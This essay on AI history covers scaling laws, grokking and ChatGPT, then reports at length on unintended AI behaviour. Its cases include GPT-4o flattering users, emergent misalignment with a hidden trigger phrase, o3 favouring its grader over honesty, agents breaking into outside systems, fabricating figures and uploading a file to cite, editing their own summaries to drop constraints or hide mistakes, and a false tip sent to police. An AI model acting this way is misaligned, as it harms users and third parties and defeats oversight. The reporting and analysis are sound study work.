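The transformer had the luck to suit graphics chips, but it also learned better than the older kind of network, which reads text in sequence. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. With the same number of weights, both predicted words near the beginning of a passage equally well, but the transformer was better at predicting later words, where there was more text to take into account.

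Larger transformers could do things that nobody had specifically trained them to do. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, could often perform a new task after being given a few examples. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor scored around the bottom 10 per cent. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* reports that many of GPT-4's abilities surprised even the people who made it. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, gives the example of a model that learns to solve mathematics problems in English, is then trained on some French literature, and can afterwards solve mathematics problems in French. Researchers had planned to make the models more capable, but could not have predicted all the abilities that resulted.

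### ChatGPT

OpenAI had most of the technology for ChatGPT well before the launch. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) describes an earlier model, InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions better by using people's judgements of its answers. For ChatGPT, the company trained a similar model for conversation and put it on a free web page.

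Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI decided in the autumn of 2022 to shelve the chatbot and work on more specialised products, then changed its mind in November when those failed to catch on with its own staff. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." According to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023), he had expected no more than one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023), was 100,000, but a million people signed up in five days.

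OpenAI's managers did not immediately try to exploit this success. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that when Brockman announced two million users in December, Sam Altman asked him to delete the tweet. Altman feared that too much excitement would provoke regulators or inflate expectations of later models. But other companies had seen how many people wanted a chatbot and hurried to release their own.

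The story of ChatGPT resembles Edison's and the ARPANET's, because OpenAI foresaw the use but misjudged its importance. On launch day, Altman wrote that language interfaces were going to be "a big deal". John Schulman, a co-founder of the company, expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public. If OpenAI had not released it, another company would probably have released something similar within a year or two, since several had comparable models. The race to build larger models might then have started later, perhaps with a different leader.

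### Grokking

One discovery about neural networks seems to have begun with a mistake. During training, a network usually gets better both at the examples it trains on and at new ones. If training goes on too long, it may start memorising its examples and get worse at new ones, so researchers normally stop.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, but with 97 numbers instead of 12. In this arithmetic, 90 + 10 = 3. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible division problems. It had practically memorised those within 1,000 training steps, but for about 100,000 steps it showed hardly any ability to solve the other half. After nearly a million steps, it was solving almost all of them. The researchers called this late improvement grokking, a science-fiction writer's word for understanding something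 completely.

Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* reports a September 2022 talk in which Alethea Power, who led the team, said that a colleague had gone on holiday and forgotten to stop a training run. MIT Technology Review gives a slightly different account, in which Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. The story is probably true. The paper doesn't mention an accident, but scientific papers rarely do, and Power had no obvious reason to invent one.

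The accident is a good example of serendipity. It was useful because the team's software kept testing the network automatically, and because they were already studying how many examples a network needs before it can generalise. But the famous million-step run was deliberate. According to the paper, the team extended the training to show how late the improvement could come.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who later took apart a similar network, found that it had learned to place the numbers around a circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the network did with rules from trigonometry such as

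cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

According to Nanda, a network first memorises the answers while a general method slowly forms alongside. Researchers often add a penalty for large weights, and the general method eventually replaces memorisation because it achieves the same accuracy with smaller weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues did not use this penalty in the million-step run.

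Grokking has had little to do with how AI developed. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, find that it occurs mostly with small artificial datasets and is not a practical concern in training frontier models. There is some contrary evidence in *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, in Communications of the ACM, which describes experiments in which networks trained on ordinary pictures became much better, very late in training, at recognising pictures that researchers had altered to fool them. Even so, companies did not need the accidental discovery of grokking, in a forgotten training run, to build chatbots.

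### The bet on scale

While some researchers were being surprised by small networks, others were spending heavily on large ones because they had measured what they would get. Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and measured how their "loss" changed. Loss is low when a model gives a high probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. For models of the best size for the available computing power, they found that

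loss = (310 million / C)^0.05

where C is the computing used in training, in petaflop/s-days. One of these is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a whole day. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so it falls by about 11 per cent.

| Computing (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability given to the right fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
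| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |

More computing lowers the loss steadily, but the gains are very expensive. To halve the loss, a company would need 2^(1/0.05), or about a million, times as much computing. Kaplan and colleagues found trends of this kind over ranges of more than ten-million-fold. The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

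This gave companies a reason to build much larger models before anyone knew what those models could do. Later in 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights as the largest model in the study. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and has called for a slowdown, had guided the scaling research.

The bet on scale was deliberate, but some of its details were wrong. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much computing to make the model about five times as large and train it on twice as much data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. Using about the same amount of computing, they trained a model with 70 billion weights that outperformed an earlier one with 280 billion.

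The formula also can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall towards zero, and nobody can predict every word of a text. Later versions add a floor:

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

Suppose 1.5 of the loss is unavoidable. When the total falls from 2.66 to 2.37, the part that training can remove falls by a quarter, from 1.16 to 0.87, and the exponent for that part is about 0.12 instead of 0.05. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that ignoring the unavoidable loss can make exponents look less than half their true size. It also finds equally regular curves when networks learn to predict random walks, so the regularity does not seem to depend on anything special about language.

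Nobody could derive these curves from theory when companies began relying on them. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers the first theory that predicts an exponent for real text when a shortage of data limits the model. The theory uses only two measurements of the text: how quickly the connection between two word fragments weakens with distance, and how much easier the next fragment becomes to guess as the model is given more of the preceding text. Its predictions matched experiments on two collections of text. No such theory exists yet for computing power, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as a local description of experiments rather than a universal theorem.

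### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

Developers have successfully used these curves to forecast the loss of large models. OpenAI fitted a curve with a floor to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, the company used the curve to predict the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own computer code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation because OpenAI did not publish the amount of computing or the size of the model.

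No one can tell from a loss of 2.1 instead of 2.4 whether a model can write a working program. OpenAI therefore also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Other abilities were harder to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet was wise without being misled by whether it paid off. Larger models had previously done worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well.

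Some of the difficulty comes from how people score the tests. If a model has to get ten word fragments in a row right, and gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If it gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Steady improvement in the model therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies a different problem with multiple-choice tests. To forecast a model's score, researchers have to predict the probabilities it will give to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent and no wrong answer more than 25 per cent. It gets the question right. If a larger model gives the right answer 40 per cent but one wrong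 answer 45 per cent, it gets the question wrong.

Forecasts of AI abilities have improved since GPT-4. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which test accuracy often followed a simple curve as computing increased, provided researchers trained all the models the same way. Individual tasks still vary a good deal. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a program that learns from past training runs how performance on a task tends to develop. On average, its forecasts were more accurate than a standard curve's.

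These results are less useful for frontier models than they look, because companies train their models differently. A model's abilities depend heavily on the later stages of training, so models that used similar amounts of computing can have very different abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling* therefore estimates the best score that developers are likely to reach with a given amount of computing, instead of the score of a particular model. That helps a company plan its next model, but only for abilities that already have a test, because the curve has to be fitted to measured scores.

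## AI behaviour that developers did not intend

Scaling curves help a company forecast its next model's capabilities, but are little help in forecasting its behaviour. Developers shape behaviour mainly in the later stages of training, by choosing which answers to reward. They call it misalignment when a model's behaviour or aims differ from what they intended. Even a simple coding mistake can cause it.

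### A reversed sign

In 2019 OpenAI was training a language model on people's preferences. People picked the best of several passages the model had written, a second model learned to turn their choices into a score, and the training program adjusted the first model to increase

score − penalty

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a model trained to score well on people's ratings, with a penalty that grew as its writing drifted away from natural language. A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the score. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural English while training pushed it towards whatever people rated lowest. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening.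 The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested adopting something like the cord that any worker in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the line.

A programmer can correct a reversed sign in minutes, but another result from the same project is more troubling because it involved no bug. The researchers wanted summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, and told raters to mark down inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. One model copied whole sentences 98 per cent of the time from the news articles and 71 per cent of the time from the posts. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 84 per cent of cases for the articles and 96 per cent for the posts. The training had worked, but the raters had rewarded something other than the quality the researchers wanted.

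### The update that flattered users

By April 2025 OpenAI was using similar methods on ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

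The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in the weight of a reward can lead training to favour a different kind of answer. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks count for 10 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The change happens when the weight of clicks passes one-third. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.

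The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who liked it. None of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, and asking people whether they like a model is a poor way to detect it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users.

OpenAI had already considered the problem, since its published rules for its models discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

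OpenAI corrected the error quickly. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added tests for flattery and planned to try some updates on volunteers first. It also promised to announce even small updates and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release despite good measurements.

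### Emergent misalignment

OpenAI's testers could have looked for flattery, but hardly anyone would have thought to test for the side effect that Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described in 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that has security holes, without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or AI.

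The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile to people. In some it said that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it suggested taking dangerous amounts of medicine. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50 per cent in some models.

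Models trained on secure code stayed normal, so further training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed normal if the user in each example had requested the code for a computer security class. The effect apparently depended on the harmful purpose that the examples implied. A plausible explanation is that training strengthened a general pattern of behaving like a malicious character, because that was an easy way to fit the examples.

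In another experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It then gave hostile answers almost only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

The discovery was also accidental. The team had trained models on insecure code to study whether a model can describe its own habits, and noticed that these models described themselves as poorly aligned with human values. The team asked the broader questions only after seeing this. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and the researchers found the real ones very surprising.

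OpenAI later found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed the effect. This is encouraging, but it helps only developers who know they have the problem.

### Learning what the grader rewards

Much of the later training of frontier models uses a grader, an automatic program that scores the model's work. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that is honest because its developers want honesty behaves exactly like one that is honest because the grader rewards it. The difference matters only when the grader's scores conflict with what the developers want, or when no grader is present.

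*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows its developers or its grader. The researchers generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's leaders valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy should have kept the promise more often if the model followed its developers, and the second if it followed the grader.

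They tried this on two versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers trained the beliefs into the model rather than stating them in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test. They also needed the two preferences to conflict, because in preliminary experiments, models that read about only one authority's preference often assumed that the others shared it. To check the method, they trained some models to please a known authority, such as users, and the method correctly identified that authority.

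The researchers repeated the experiment across 14 coding tests with trivial matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while the results of conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. Someone relying on a model's written reasoning would have missed some of this. In one set of tests, the o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts but reasoned about it in only 30 to 32 per cent.

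These versions of o3 came from a training run that built abilities but included no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that the public used. Højmark and colleagues also tested mostly coding, and a model may behave differently in ordinary conversation. Still, more training made o3 follow its grader more, although nobody had set out to teach it to do that.

Models probably learn to guess what the grader wants partly because doing so helps with almost every kind of task. Suppose a company divides 10,000 rounds of training equally among 10 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can earn rewards in 1,000 rounds, while guessing what the grader wants can earn them in all 10,000. With 100 kinds of task, the narrow habit can earn rewards in only 100 rounds. If this reasoning is right, developers who vary the training to make a model more generally useful may also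 strengthen its unwanted habit of guessing what the grader wants.

A model's habit of guessing what its grader rewards would be hard to train away. Developers normally correct bad behaviour by penalising it, but a model that correctly guesses what the grader now rewards will earn high scores without changing its strategy.

### The incidents of 2026

Many companies now use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as web browsers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

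People had made a mistake in those tests too. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected, according to the company's explanation quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that one model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but others carried on.

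OpenAI had also not disclosed an earlier episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had known about the posts, but said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

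On 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six cases, which ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes:

- An unreleased model added instructions to disregard its normal constraints to the summaries from which it continued its own work. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, altered similar summaries to hide mistakes.
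- A model looking for earnings figures used access keys it had found online without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up.
- A model that had worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes needed a source, so it put a file on the internet and cited that.
- Models used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents with instructions to use only local files shared them through a public website.

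Several of these behaviours look more like attempts to satisfy a grader than like rebellion. For example, a citation to a file the model has just uploaded is worthless to a reader, but it may satisfy a grader that checks only whether a citation exists.

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can report a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, which include those with outside victims, have no deadline. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the process a step in the right direction but "internal and voluntary".

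Anthropic followed on 9 October with a report on Claude's actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes most of these actions as persistence, in which Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. One model exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Another had a practice copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load or closed, it submitted the real one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, which the police site marked as spam. The model's instructions did not forbid submitting forms, and Anthropic thought it was producing sample text rather than trying to deceive anyone.

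Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also began to remove or fix training tasks that rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. The company had therefore been rewarding some of the persistence it did not want, much as OpenAI's raters had rewarded copying in 2019. New software for blocking unsafe actions stopped all the reported cases when Anthropic tested it on them, but this was to be expected because the software was designed after they occurred. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House now requires AI companies to tell the people affected by such incidents.

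### Faster discovery, cheaper correction

Developers have found these errors much sooner than people found the harm from lead or CFCs.

| Error | Began | Developer noticed | First main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | Old version restored by about 29 April |
| Claude's access to outside organisations | April 2026 | 23 July | Cybersecurity tests stopped the same day |
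| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | Wider internet cut-off, announced 9 October |

According to Anthropic, the second case was discovered about three months after it began. Even that delay is short compared with the two years between the Comet's first passenger flight and the discovery of its fatigue cracks. AI companies keep transcripts of what a model did, so investigators rarely have to recover physical evidence, and they can withdraw a faulty model in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

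But the comparison is biased in AI's favour, because ChatGPT is only four years old and every error found in it so far was found within that time. A harm that takes twenty years to appear cannot have been found yet. After the flattery episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this had not been a primary focus a year earlier. If such advice slightly worsens many people's judgement or relationships, the harm may be as hard to detect as the effect of lead on children, and researchers may again struggle to find enough unexposed people for comparison.

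An incident can be discovered quickly only if somebody is looking for it. Anthropic's July review concentrated on cybersecurity tests, but the police tip came from a different kind of evaluation and was sent five days before the review began. The police called the delay of more than two months unacceptable. OpenAI's first six cases included one from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, so other developers waited eleven months to learn from it.

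Developers can easily correct unwanted behaviour when they have a good earlier version to return to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Correction is harder when the behaviour grows along with the abilities the company wants. OpenAI could return to the earlier o3, but it would lose much of what the later training achieved. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, accepts that developers can learn by releasing models gradually and finding the underlying problem, but he compares patching one symptom after another to sitting on a time bomb.

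### How often it happens

OpenAI warned that its six reports should not be taken as evidence of how often misalignment occurs. Calculating a rate requires counting every occasion on which the behaviour occurred and every occasion on which it could have. Disclosed incidents provide neither count, because they include only the cases that somebody noticed and the company chose to publish or had to. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. A rise in disclosures could mean that models are behaving worse, that people are using them more, or that companies are looking harder and being more open.

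Giving the total number of cases examined does not necessarily make incident counts easier to interpret. Three break-ins in about 141,000 test runs is a rate of one in 47,000. When Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, it found four cases of models reaching the open internet, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but Claude had not become that much safer. The larger search probably included a great many transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to do such a thing.

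A better way to measure such behaviour is to check every task in a sample of ordinary work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI did this with coding tasks from its own employees. In about one task in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. A company that gave the model 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about 25 such actions daily, few of which would be published as incidents. The figure applies to one model and one group of users, and leaves out anything the checkers failed to recognise.

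Any search for misbehaviour will also miss some kinds of it. OpenAI has used AI models to search real conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and found violations of its rules about twice as often there as elsewhere. But searching these conversations would be a poor way to catch flattery, which tends to please people.

The research organisation METR (2026) finds some reassurance in the fact that OpenAI detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment and told METR about them, which suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This inference is reasonable for tendencies that are equally visible, but weaker for a model that misbehaves only when nobody is checking, because the cases that monitors catch are likely to be the clumsier ones.

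Outsiders could help estimate how many incidents the companies miss. Suppose a company searches a set of transcripts and finds 20 incidents, and an independent team searches the same set and finds 10, 5 of which the company also found. The company caught 5 of the outsiders' 10, which suggests that it catches about half of all incidents. Its 20 would then be about half of a true total of 40. This total would be too low if both teams noticed the same obvious cases and overlooked the same subtle ones.

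## Attempts to set the pace of AI development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading company stopped. Google was training its first Gemini models by May, and in July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. OpenAI did not train GPT-5 then, but Sam Altman said in April that the company had no plans to do so for some time, so the letter probably made no difference there either.

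In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues wrote that it would be risky and difficult to stop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*, quotes them as calling it "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Barnett and colleagues hold a similar view, that the path is fixed.

By the end of 2026 Altman was asking for limits on superintelligence, and the heads of several rival companies had agreed that AI was moving too fast. The first large public sign of the change was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, so that people could slow down later if they chose to.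 The signers said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that the tools for doing it together did not exist. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) overstates their request by describing it as a call for a coordinated slowdown.

### The evidence that changed Amodei's mind

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for a slowdown now. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

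Two developments persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

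The forecast about the internet expresses a worry and isn't based on a calculation, but people will be able to check it by September 2027. The claim about self-improvement is already open to some doubt. OpenAI also measured a steep acceleration in 2026, but it attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI measured only the first stage of training, so both companies may be right. But if OpenAI's explanation applies more widely, limits on self-improvement would slow AI less than Amodei expects.

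Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the essay, as did Altman and Musk. Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping, and Amodei had said much the same.

### What the companies stopped

In August, before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, later training that rewards good answers, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It was also holding back the largest such run it had ever planned. OpenAI had found that its next major model, Astra, might be able to hack well enough to cross a limit in its safety rules. Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI was also building a monitor to alert people within 30 minutes if a model's reasoning looked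 suspicious, which required 20 per cent more computing.

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

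On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's main step: it had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety work by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved to safety and security teams, with more than 100 people to follow, and the company fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

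The companies gave something up by pausing, so these pauses were more than words. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough, and Amodei described Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. AI companies also kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before it announced the hold, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of November, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

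### The White House accord

Donald Trump refused to slow AI down, but on 29 September he signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they break into other systems, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the result. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

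The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or standard testing method. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

The September text had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Each company is now to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date was set for the auditors to finish their work. The new dates at least let outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor on time.

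### Amodei's five principles

Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough, because one careless company could endanger everybody. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes a federal law built on five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details, and says that the law would cover only frontier companies:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, not just before selling it, and would report serious incidents.
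2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
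5. Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but gives no levels.

The fourth principle is the most original. Suppose an AI takes 100 days to build its successor, which takes 50 days to build the next, and so on, with the time halving at each step. Then

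100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200 days

All the generations arrive within 200 days, however many there are. Real development would run into chip shortages and slow experiments long before that, but the calculation shows why people worry about losing track. A compulsory 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new frontier models, which would allow 26.

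The wait limits the number of steps but not their size. A company could also try to avoid it by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable", so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how the law defined that phrase. During the wait, an older model could continue the work.

The third principle has gone furthest in practice. Anthropic committed itself to it in September and has begun working with embedded evaluators, who may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company can remove sensitive material but not findings that merely look bad. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that the arrangement lets other people watch Anthropic but does not slow it down. That was a fair description of the September plan, but the delay in November partly answers the objection.

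### A speed limit measured in surprise

OpenAI has proposed limits too. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Eight days later Altman and Brockman added that there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and that these limits could rise as safety methods improve. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

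A limit needs a measurement, and Pachocki suggests perplexity, alongside others. Its logarithm is the loss from the scaling laws, so lower is better. If *p* is the probability a model gives to the fragment that really comes next in a text it has not seen, then

log-perplexity = average of −log(*p*)

The table turns OpenAI's figures into a typical probability for the right fragment, on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural ones.

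| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematics problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects new abilities to appear in the last range, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is a good reason to be careful before entering that range, and it is also a weakness in the measure.

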